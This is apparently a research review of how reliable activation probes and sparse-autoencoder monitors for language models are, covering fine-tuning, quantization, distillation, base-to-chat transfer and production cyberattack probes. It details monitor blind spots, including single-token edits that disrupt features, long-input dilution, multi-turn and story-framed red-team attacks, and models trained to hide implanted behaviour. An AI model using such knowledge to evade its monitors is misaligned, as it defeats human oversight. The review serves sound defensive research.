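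Changing one token, chosen to disturb the SAE, reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20% to 30%. The researchers had also paired each text with an unrelated one, selected so that the overlap was below 30% (35% in the smallest model). By this measure, a text with one altered token was about as different from its original as an unrelated text was.

Linear probes were far more robust to the same altered texts. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each collection, for instance to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points on the altered texts, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests. The activations therefore still contained the information the probes needed, and most of the disruption arose in the SAE.

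Li and colleagues chose the tokens to disturb the SAE, so their comparison favors the probes. Tokens chosen to disturb the probes could have affected them more. The comparison is also between a single yes-or-no decision from the probe and a long list of SAE features. A classifier that used the whole list might have been as stable as the probe, but they did not test one.

Ordinary changes are more relevant to most operators. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini replace one word in each text with a synonym, and the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and the SAE. Yet this did not switch off any of the individual features they were following, which were the strongest ones for each text. (It did not switch any new ones on either, but they had looked for this among the features with the lowest values, many of which probably never switch on for any text.)

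The two results fit the table of dropout rates. The strongest features are far above the cutoff and stay active after small changes, while the weakest ones switch on and off. Overlap counts strong and weak features equally, so it can fall by 30% while the features an operator would notice stay active. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant context or a wrapper around the prompt changes the set of active features more than small local edits do.

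### Features that miss similar texts

A feature can also be off for texts that clearly match its label. The usual way of labelling features can't reveal this, because it starts from the texts that switch the feature on. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) collected 15 texts that switch each feature on and had a language model write ten similar ones. For a feature that responds to watermelons, the model might write about a watermelon-eating competition. Sensitivity here is the share of the new texts that switch the feature on.

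The measure works only if the generated texts match the feature's real examples. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 62 generated texts that had failed to switch on their feature. They found 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

Average sensitivity in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Some features were far less sensitive. In one of the largest SAEs, 1,347 features had a clear meaning according to an automated test, but 82 of them responded to at most half of the matching texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

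One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may be off for algebra if algebra has its own feature. A feature for harmful requests could fail in the same way on some category of harm, and an operator who had read only its label and the examples that activate it most strongly would not know.

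These averages are probably too favourable for SAE features in general. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that did not reliably respond to short excerpts. This removed 51% of the features they sampled from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest.

Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity rises when more features are on at once, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it falls for rare features. The results may differ because the studies count different cases. Tian and colleagues start mainly from a feature's strongest examples, which are less likely to be missed when the cutoff is lower. Huang and colleagues count every text for which the feature is on, and a lower cutoff adds many texts for which it is barely on. Their result is more relevant to an operator who needs a feature to catch weak cases as well as obvious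 ones.

### From a base model to its chat version

SAEs take a lot of compute to train, and most are trained on base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. How well they work on the chat version depends partly on the measure used. *SAEs Usually Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat versions' activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the chat versions. The exceptions were the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much, and a small group of activations with very large norms, mostly at special tokens and line breaks. For Mistral, training the SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the second problem, compared with the 800 million needed to train a new one.

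In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from that of changing the text. They trained SAEs on six base models and measured the share of activation variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching from web text to chat conversations increased this error by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The total of 7% to 8% is modest, and the Qwen models showed almost no deterioration.

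The features that were on had changed much more. Galichin and colleagues took the tokens at which the two versions' activations differed substantially, 13% to 17% of the total, and divided the number of features on in both versions by the number on in either. The result was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation has 100 features on, so the two versions shared between 18 and 67 of them.

They conclude that chat training repurposes existing features. But they used TopK SAEs, whose weakest features change easily, and this may explain some of the difference. An overlap of 67 out of 100 is about what Li and colleagues found after replacing one word with a synonym. Weak features alone seem unlikely to explain the lower end, where there were only 18 shared features.

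In a case study of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features whose values rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. The two models received the requests in different formats, and the researchers read the activations at different tokens, which could account for some of the mismatch. The researchers then combined the chat model's features into one direction and added it to that model's activations, which made it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. A direction built from the base model's list made it refuse fewer than 5%.

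An operator who picked a harm feature by studying the base model could therefore be monitoring the wrong feature in the chat model, even though the SAE as a whole still reconstructs activations well.

SAEs seem to transfer least well from base to chat models in late layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) finds that SAEs transfer from the base to the chat version of Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, at every tested layer except the deepest. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an SAE from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B reproduces only half of the variance in the chat version's last layer. Even so, changing selected features in that layer altered the outcome in all 30 test cases.

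An SAE with lower reconstruction error isn't necessarily a better detector. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for base models had larger reconstruction errors than SAEs for fine-tuned models but were far better at detecting AI-generated text.

### SAE probes against linear probes on new data

A classifier can take SAE features as inputs instead of the raw activation that a linear probe on the same layer uses. The features contain no more information than the activation, because the encoder computes them from it, and they may contain less, because the encoder discards low scores. However, a classifier limited to a few meaningful features may have fewer opportunities to learn shortcuts. If so, it should do relatively well when the test data differ from the training data.

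In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They chose the task to find out whether SAEs were worth pursuing. The SAE-based probes generalised worse than linear probes to data unlike those used in training. The team published the result as informal research notes, and its members disagreed about how much this one task should count against SAEs, but it is the most direct comparison available for an operator choosing a monitor for harmful prompts.

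Broader comparisons are also unfavourable, though less clearly so. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but combinations of probes that included them did not consistently beat combinations that left them out. SAEs helped expose misleading correlations in the training data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers describe these results as "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones.

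*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports more mixed results. It tests whether probes can detect that a question is answerable, training them on one dataset and testing them on four others. Linear probes on the residual stream did better than SAE features on the original dataset. On the other four, some SAE features transferred well and others did not, and the linear probes' performance also varied a great deal. An SAE feature may therefore generalise better than a probe in a particular case, but an operator would need labelled data from the new setting to know which feature to choose.

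### One feature, several features or a classifier

A monitor that reads a single feature can't distinguish between requests that fall below the feature's cutoff. Suppose the feature is on for 87% of harmful requests. For the other 13% its value is exactly zero, as it is for most harmless requests, so no threshold can catch them without flagging nearly everything. This is worse than a drop in all of a linear probe's scores, because the operator can respond to that by lowering the threshold. The simplest remedy is to read the feature's score aᵢ before φ sets it to zero. That score changes gradually as the text changes, but the operator is then using a linear probe whose weights come from the SAE instead of from labelled examples.

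Using several features together can catch harmful requests that a single feature misses. If three features each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of requests. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, and each extra feature also adds false alarms. Still, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that accuracy on ordinary classification tasks rises from 76.6% with the best single feature to 87.4% with the best five. Single features were only slightly more accurate than those from an SAE with random, untrained decoder directions, which reached 70.9%. A single feature's moderate accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept named in the feature's label.

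The refusal study shows a similar spread across features. Galichin and colleagues tried to use different numbers of SAE features to reconstruct the direction in the chat model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. The best single feature was 84° from that direction, nearly a right angle. Combining eight features reduced the angle to 73°, and combining 64 reduced it to 59°. A concept that a linear probe can read as one direction may have no close counterpart among the SAE's features.

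A classifier over all the features should be the least affected by the cutoff, because it adds up weighted feature values and the total barely changes when a feature with a value near zero switches off. Changes in which features are active therefore matter much less than you would expect from the overlap figures. But the classifier can still learn shortcuts, and its weights on thousands of features are harder to interpret than one labelled feature, which removes much of the reason for using an SAE.

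The choice also matters when the model changes. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows SAEs while a model trains repeatedly on its own output. The frozen SAEs became worse at reconstructing activations, especially in later layers, but training the SAEs further largely reversed this. In the Pythia models, the full set of features still contained the information needed for the test tasks, but individual features had become less informative. In Gemma, the effect on features depended on the layer and the measure. An operator watching one feature in Pythia would therefore have lost part of the signal, though a classifier refitted on all the features could have recovered it. The restored reconstruction would not have revealed the loss, so the operator would have to retest the feature on labelled examples from the changed model.

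## What fine-tuning, quantization and distillation do to a frozen probe

A developer may well compress a model or train it further without updating its monitors. The probe then applies its old weight vector w to activations produced by new weights. As the previous section described, a sparse autoencoder can still work overall after such an update while individual features stop working. The effect on a linear probe depends on how far the update moves activations along w.

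### Three kinds of update

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. The goal is to reduce the memory the model needs without changing its outputs.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. A cheap and popular form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each weight matrix W as it is and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + c·BA

Here c is a constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. A matrix with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns holds 12.8 million weights, but with r = 16 the addition has only about 115,000 trainable numbers. The developer can keep the addition as a separate adapter or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter on a model that is already quantized.

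Distillation here means fine-tuning on text that a stronger model wrote. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing base models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1 to make small reasoning models. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, also involves fine-tuning. None of the updates in this section rewards the model for its score on a probe.

### Which updates make a probe stale

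Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes covered four tasks:

- harmful requests
- text containing personal information
- the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, the collection Tsatsos also used (Duan calls this the refusal probe, although it doesn't measure whether the model refuses)
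- high-stakes as opposed to low-stakes requests, built from templates

The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), the same three adapters merged into the weights, and a QLoRA adapter for safety. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six fixed layers. There were five probes per layer, each trained on a different subsample. This gave 2,520 combinations, or cells, excluding some quantized versions of Gemma that were unavailable.

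| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

In both models, quantization causes large drops far less often than fine-tuning. With the cutoff for a large drop set anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, large drops occur in less than 7% of cases under quantization and more than 35% under every kind of fine-tuning. But although the main grid has 2,520 cells, it contains only eight separately trained adapters, four for each model, since merging an adapter changes almost nothing. The exact percentages could therefore be quite different with other training data. Duan did train the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in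 AUC varied by at most 0.024.

Part of QLoRA's apparent disadvantage may come from the training data. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, whereas the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training.

### Why some probes are more fragile

The results differed even more between tasks. This table includes all updates, quantization among them:

| Probe | Original AUC | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
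|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

A third of these cells come from quantized models, where large drops are rare, so the last column understates the damage from fine-tuning. Duan's counts imply that at least 82% of the fine-tuned cells for the personal information probe had a large drop, compared with at most 12% for the refusal probe.

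Some of this spread comes from using the change in AUC as the measure. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, a probe that starts at an AUC of 0.993 has to lose about 35% of the separation between its classes before its AUC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only about 19%. The probe for personal information would therefore have more large drops even if every update removed the same share of each probe's separation.

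Duan suggests two further reasons. First, a narrow distinction, such as whether a text contains a phone number, may lie in directions where activations vary little, and fine-tuning may displace these more easily. Second, the privacy adapters directly retrained how the model handles such text. But directly training a behaviour doesn't always make its probe stale, since the refusal probe stayed fairly stable after safety training.

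The detection rates again fell much more than the AUC. For harmful requests, a median loss of 0.024 in AUC came with a loss of 10 percentage points in detection at 1% false positives. These figures are noisy because the test sets had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring prompts. Detection fell less for personal information, probably because the probe detected little at that threshold to begin with.

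An operator with many probes could decide which to check first by predicting how much an update will change each probe's AUC. Duan trained a model to make this prediction from information available before the update, such as the task, the layer and the distance between the class means. For a kind of update the model had never seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen language model, its predictions were barely better than the averages (0.67 against 0.64).

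### A stable probe on a less safe model

Quantization can leave a probe's direction almost unchanged while the model's behaviour deteriorates. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models, of up to about 7 billion parameters, with less compressed baselines. In nine of the 45, a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods that Duan also tested.

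Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction in the activations of the GPTQ and AWQ versions. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was always above 0.97, a rotation of less than 14°, and the size of the rotation didn't distinguish the versions that had lost their refusals from those that hadn't. Kadadekar did not run a frozen probe, but the two studies together suggest that a probe for harmful requests could keep working in a model that has largely stopped refusing them. That makes the probe more valuable, but the operator can't take its steady accuracy as evidence that the model is still safe.

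### Rotation with little loss

Distillation and instruction tuning change a model much more than a small adapter does, but in Tsatsos's experiments the frozen probes performed almost as well after either one. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, DeepSeek's distilled version and the original developer's chat version. He tested each probe on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data.

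He also measured the angle θ by which the safety direction, the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated. If each class is spread equally in every direction and w points along the old safety direction, then by the cosine rule from the first section, the frozen probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a refitted probe would find.

To measure the share kept, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation with d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), the inverse of the formula in the first section, and divided the frozen probe's separation by the refitted probe's. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the AUCs of 0.875 and 0.881 correspond to separations of about 1.63 and 1.67.

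| Base model | Successor | Rotation θ | cos θ | Share of separation kept | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.006 |
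| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.006 |

The classes are somewhat further apart in the successors than in the base model, so the frozen probe's AUC can rise even though it captures less than the full separation. In every successor, a refitted probe had a higher AUC than the original probe did in the base model, by up to 0.052.

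In all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept more than cos θ, probably because w does not point along the safety direction. Logistic regression gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class vary a lot, so w can end up at a large angle to the line between the class means. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) found average angles of about 59° to 70° between the two on four tasks in other models.

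A made-up example shows why this helps the probe. Let the vector between the class means have length 1, with a component of 0.8 along w and 0.6 perpendicular to it. Suppose an update rotates only the perpendicular component, by 50°, and keeps it perpendicular to w. This rotates the safety direction by about 29°, so the formula predicts that the probe keeps 87% of the gap. But the component along w is still 0.8, so the probe keeps the whole gap.

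Tsatsos calls this result exploratory. It rests on four models, and in the chat versions two probes kept more than cos θ and two kept less. The angle is a poor predictor. The rotation was also largely not specific to safety. Distillation rotated 38 other directions by similar amounts, and he had built those from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt is longer than the median.

Reinforcement learning alone seems to change these activations far less. In a preliminary run on models trained this way from the same base models, the activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.002. Because the activations changed so little, this run doesn't test the probes' robustness.

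### What the surviving probes read

A probe could keep working after an update because it mostly detects the prompt's wording, which the update can't change. To check for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best of them used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. The probes on the base models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, so the signal that survived the update there included more than keywords.

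The case is weaker on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier's AUC there was 0.640 and the probes' ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, so the weakest probe led by only 0.03. The frozen probes also held up here when applied to the successor models, with AUC changes of −0.015 to +0.053, but their AUC had less room to fall.

The threshold transferred less well to the distilled models. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. The ranking of prompts hardly changed, so the scores must have shifted upwards.

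### Why the two studies disagree

Duan found that a light adapter often makes a probe stale, while Tsatsos found that heavy retraining hardly affects one. They disagree less than this suggests, because they mostly tested different tasks. On XSTest, the task they share, Duan's probes lost a median of only 0.005. Duan's large losses came mainly from probes for personal information and harmful requests in other datasets.

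The two papers also summarise their results differently. Duan counts individual cells with a large drop, while Tsatsos averages over eight groups of prompts. In an additional test at one fixed layer, the frozen probe's score on distilled Llama fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events, which Duan would have counted as a large drop.

Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts, whereas Duan used the same six layers throughout. This choice of layers probably explains little of the difference between their results. When Tsatsos applied a simpler difference-of-means probe at every layer of every network, the worst average loss was 0.030.

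The kind of training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Duan starts from finished chat models and trains some of them on one narrow task, while Tsatsos turns base models into general assistants or reasoners. Narrow training might mostly change the directions that a related probe reads. But in Duan's repair experiments, the probe for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC after either safety or privacy training, so a match between the training and the probe can't be the whole explanation.

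The studies also probed different tokens. Tsatsos fed the models raw text and averaged the activations over its last eight tokens, all of which belong to the request. Duan used each model's chat format and probed only the final token, which comes after the request, just before the model answers. Nobody appears to have varied the token, the task and the kind of training one at a time on the same models, but there is separate evidence that the token's position matters.

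### Where post-training changes the activations

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions (after instruction tuning and any later stages). The main task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained probes on one version and tested them on the other, both at the tokens of the text and at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms.

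The probes lost very little at the text tokens, at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. At the answer position, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the last third of the network. A drop in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. The probes still worked to some extent there, and Laubrock describes the answer position as "reorganized rather than replaced".

The evidence for the text tokens is weaker than it sounds, because many probes there ranked nearly every pair of texts correctly, and small losses don't show up in scores that high. Only the short chat messages were hard enough to test the probes informatively. The largest loss for any model on those messages was 0.16, which still supports the contrast.

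Laubrock also copied activations from one version of a model into another and checked how the receiving version's answers changed. In the two models tested this way on the authorship task, copying the text tokens' activations from the middle layers onwards had no effect, but copying those of the tokens after the text largely made the receiving version answer like the other. Results in the lower layers were mixed, and in one model copying the text tokens' activations there also changed the answers.

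This fits the difference between Duan and Tsatsos, since each read from the kind of position where Laubrock's results would predict their finding, but it doesn't test that explanation. Duan's models had already been through post-training, and the XSTest probe that read the final token was stable anyway. Typing errors can also do the most damage to a single-token probe when they fall at the end of the prompt, so an operator has two reasons to try averaging over several tokens of the request.

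### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and the median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the signal had survived. But in four of six model families, Laubrock found at least one collection of texts on which even probes trained on the post-trained version did worse at the answer position than those trained on the base model.

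Refitting needs labelled examples, but if the signal has only moved, an operator can try to move it back without them. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the new one and finds a matrix A that maps each new activation h′ close to the old activation h of the same prompt. In its simplest form, this means choosing A to minimise

Σ |A h′(x) − h(x)|²

over the prompts x. The old probe then scores the mapped activation:

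s = w·(A h′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

The last form shows that the repair amounts to a new weight vector, Aᵀw, so the repaired probe takes no more computation than the old one.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from three kinds of fine-tuning, using separate prompts to fit the map between the two models. In 105 cells the probe had lost too little performance to need repair, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. The AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 for personal information (originally 0.855) and to between 0.954 and 0.958 for harmful requests (originally 0.951). Maps fitted to wrongly paired prompts made the probes much worse, so the gain came from matching the two models.

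The rule for success was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or restored AUC to above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 and came back to 0.85 would pass. On average, the two most fragile probes did much better than the rule required, but the rule ignores detection at a strict threshold, which falls most in other tests.

The operator also has to keep the old model, or at least its activations for a set of prompts. Realignment can only restore the old probe, including its mistakes, and is designed to undo every difference between the two models. If the update taught the model a new way to misbehave that ordinary prompts don't reveal, there is no reason to expect the map to help.

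### Moving a probe to a different model

The same idea can carry a probe to a model that isn't a successor to the original. Alpman and Altun tested 30 transfers among six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each transfer, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset through both models and fitted a rotation R (adapted where the models differ in width) that brings the original model's activations as close as possible to the new model's. Applying R to the original probe w gives the new model's probe, Rw.

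They measured success as the share of above-chance AUC that the probe keeps, (AUC − 0.5) for the transferred probe divided by the same quantity for a probe trained on the new model. The table shows their results for 12 of the transfers, with probes that use the difference between class means as w:

| Property | Transferred probe's AUC | AUC of a probe trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data | 0.978 | 0.980 |
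| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Difficulty of maths problems | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| True or false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.78 |

On the first three, the transferred probes kept about 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC. Those three are properties of the prompt, so they stay the same whichever model reads it. Sycophancy depends on the model, because models differ in when they change an answer to agree with the user. A probe that correctly predicts one model's sycophancy can be wrong about another's. Alpman and Altun estimate that this disagreement between models accounts for 31% of the loss over all the sycophancy prompts, and the changed direction for the rest.

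With 600 unlabelled sentences, five maps more flexible than a rotation brought the activations closer together than the rotation did, but they transferred the probe less well. Their median AUC over the four main tasks was between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. A flexible map can reduce its error by shrinking directions in which ordinary text varies little, and those directions may contain part of the signal for a task. A rotation preserves all lengths within the space that the sentences cover. Realignment after fine-tuning calls for caution too, because a close match on ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee that the probe will work.

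The type of probe also mattered. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms on harmless XSTest prompts, transferred mean-difference probes caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86.0% for probes trained on the new model. Transferred logistic-regression probes caught only 50.7%. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold on harmless prompts from a different collection, the false alarm rate rose to 31% for the transferred probes and 27% for the new model's own, so most of those false alarms were not due to the transfer.

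An operator who still has the labelled prompts has little reason to transfer the old probe. On XSTest, four or fewer labelled examples were enough to train a new probe that matched the transferred one, and on the maths problems it took 57. Alpman and Altun recommend transfer mainly when the original data are gone or the owner can't share them.

### Truth probes after a model's beliefs change

An update can also change what a model believes, which makes it unclear what a frozen probe should output. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied models trained on about 40,000 invented documents, such as letters and news articles, about a fictional company and its AI. Researchers use this method to deliberately give a model a false belief or an unusual behaviour. In a second stage, the models learned to hide the behaviour.

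Before this training, they fitted truth probes on simple statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. Afterwards, the frozen probes still separated true statements of this kind from false ones. The AUC fell from 1.000 to about 0.98 in Qwen3-14B and to 0.964 in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes did worse on statements about whether a person, company or thing exists, with real examples such as Marie Curie and unreal ones such as Harry Potter or invented names:

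| Training stage | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B, grafted | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| After the documents | 0.649 | 0.753 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| After learning to hide the behaviour, from good and bad examples | 0.751 | 0.831 | 0.804 | 0.833 |
| After learning to hide the behaviour, from good examples only | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.817 | 0.827 |

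For the grafted versions, the researchers trained the adapter on the base model and then added the resulting weight change to the chat model. Grafting protected the probe considerably in Qwen but made little difference in Llama. Further training can also make a frozen probe more accurate, as it did for Qwen in the last row.

The fall to 0.649 might mean that the probe had become less accurate on this kind of statement, or it might reflect a change in the model's answers. When asked whether Harry Potter is real, the original Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 1%, and the model trained directly on the documents gave it 55%. A probe that tracks what the model represents as true should then score the statement higher, and a researcher who labels the statement false would count the higher score as an error.

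The details don't fully support that reading either. The gap between real and made-up names narrowed in the model's answers because the made-up names became more believable, but it narrowed in the probe's scores mainly because the average for real names fell from 76% to 60%. Nutter and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much of the decline comes from an outdated probe and how much from a change in what the model believes.

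### How little of this concerns deception

None of these studies tests a frozen probe for strategic deception on an updated model. Duan and Tsatsos tested probes that classify prompts. Laubrock's tasks included fake hotel reviews, but people wrote the reviews and the model only judged them. The truth probes come closer, but truth is a different target from deception.

Two results suggest that deception probes might fare worse than probes for harmful requests. First, deception probes usually read the model's response, and in 12 cells where Duan compared probes on the response with probes on the prompt, the AUC fell by 0.082 for the response and 0.030 for the prompt. Second, deception is something a model does, like sycophancy, and probes for sycophancy transferred less well between models than probes for properties of the prompt. Both results are weak evidence, because the first comes from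 few cells and the second concerns a different behaviour and a switch to an unrelated model.

A direct test would need a model that lies before and after an update, and such models are hard to obtain. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie for research may not hold the beliefs their answers are meant to contradict. If the training has changed what the model believes, its false answers are sincere, and a deception probe is right not to flag them.

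## Probes in deployed systems

Several AI companies now run probes on real traffic. Most published results concern misuse by users, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Real traffic adds two difficulties to those in the earlier sections. Inputs can be hundreds of times longer than the training examples, and harmful requests are so rare that most alarms are false even when the false-positive rate is low.

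### Why long inputs defeat a probe trained on short ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a team at Google DeepMind tried to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had about 3,200 examples, almost all short prompts. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and a user can put a harmful request anywhere in a large body of code. The team built test inputs of this kind, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

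Such inputs cause trouble when the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. If sⱼ is the score of token j in an input of n tokens, three common rules are

mean: s = (1/n) Σ sⱼ

attention: s = Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

maximum: s = maxⱼ sⱼ

where aⱼ is a learned measure of how important the token is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, that every other token scores −1, and that attention gives a harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

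| Rule | Score in a 200-token prompt | Score in a 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.75 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 9.97 | −0.42 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean and attention rules catch the request in the short prompt but miss it in the long one, because the ordinary tokens outweigh it. The maximum rule instead produces more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, the false alarm rate is 0.02% for harmless 200-token prompts and 59% for harmless 900,000-token prompts.

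Kramár and colleagues tried two remedies. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. Their second probe takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. Text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single stray token has less influence than under a plain maximum. They also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe similar to MultiMax.

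The table gives error rates in percent. Each probe has one threshold, chosen on separate data with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Classifier | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Missed attacks, multi-turn | Missed attacks, red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
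| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Attention in rolling windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The rolling-window design reduced the share of attacks missed on long inputs from 88% to 3% without training on any long examples. Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve's result isolates the effect of design less well, since the scores that guided its search were partly based on long inputs.

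On long inputs, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe raised no false alarms but missed most of the attacks, as the dilution example would predict. This contradicts their statement at one point that attention probes flag too many harmless long inputs.

### What better designs left unsolved

The multi-turn attacks start with innocent questions and become malicious over several messages. The training set contained only 41 of them, and the rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of those in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the red-team prompts by recasting each attack as part of a story. The rolling-window probe did barely better on these than a plain attention probe.

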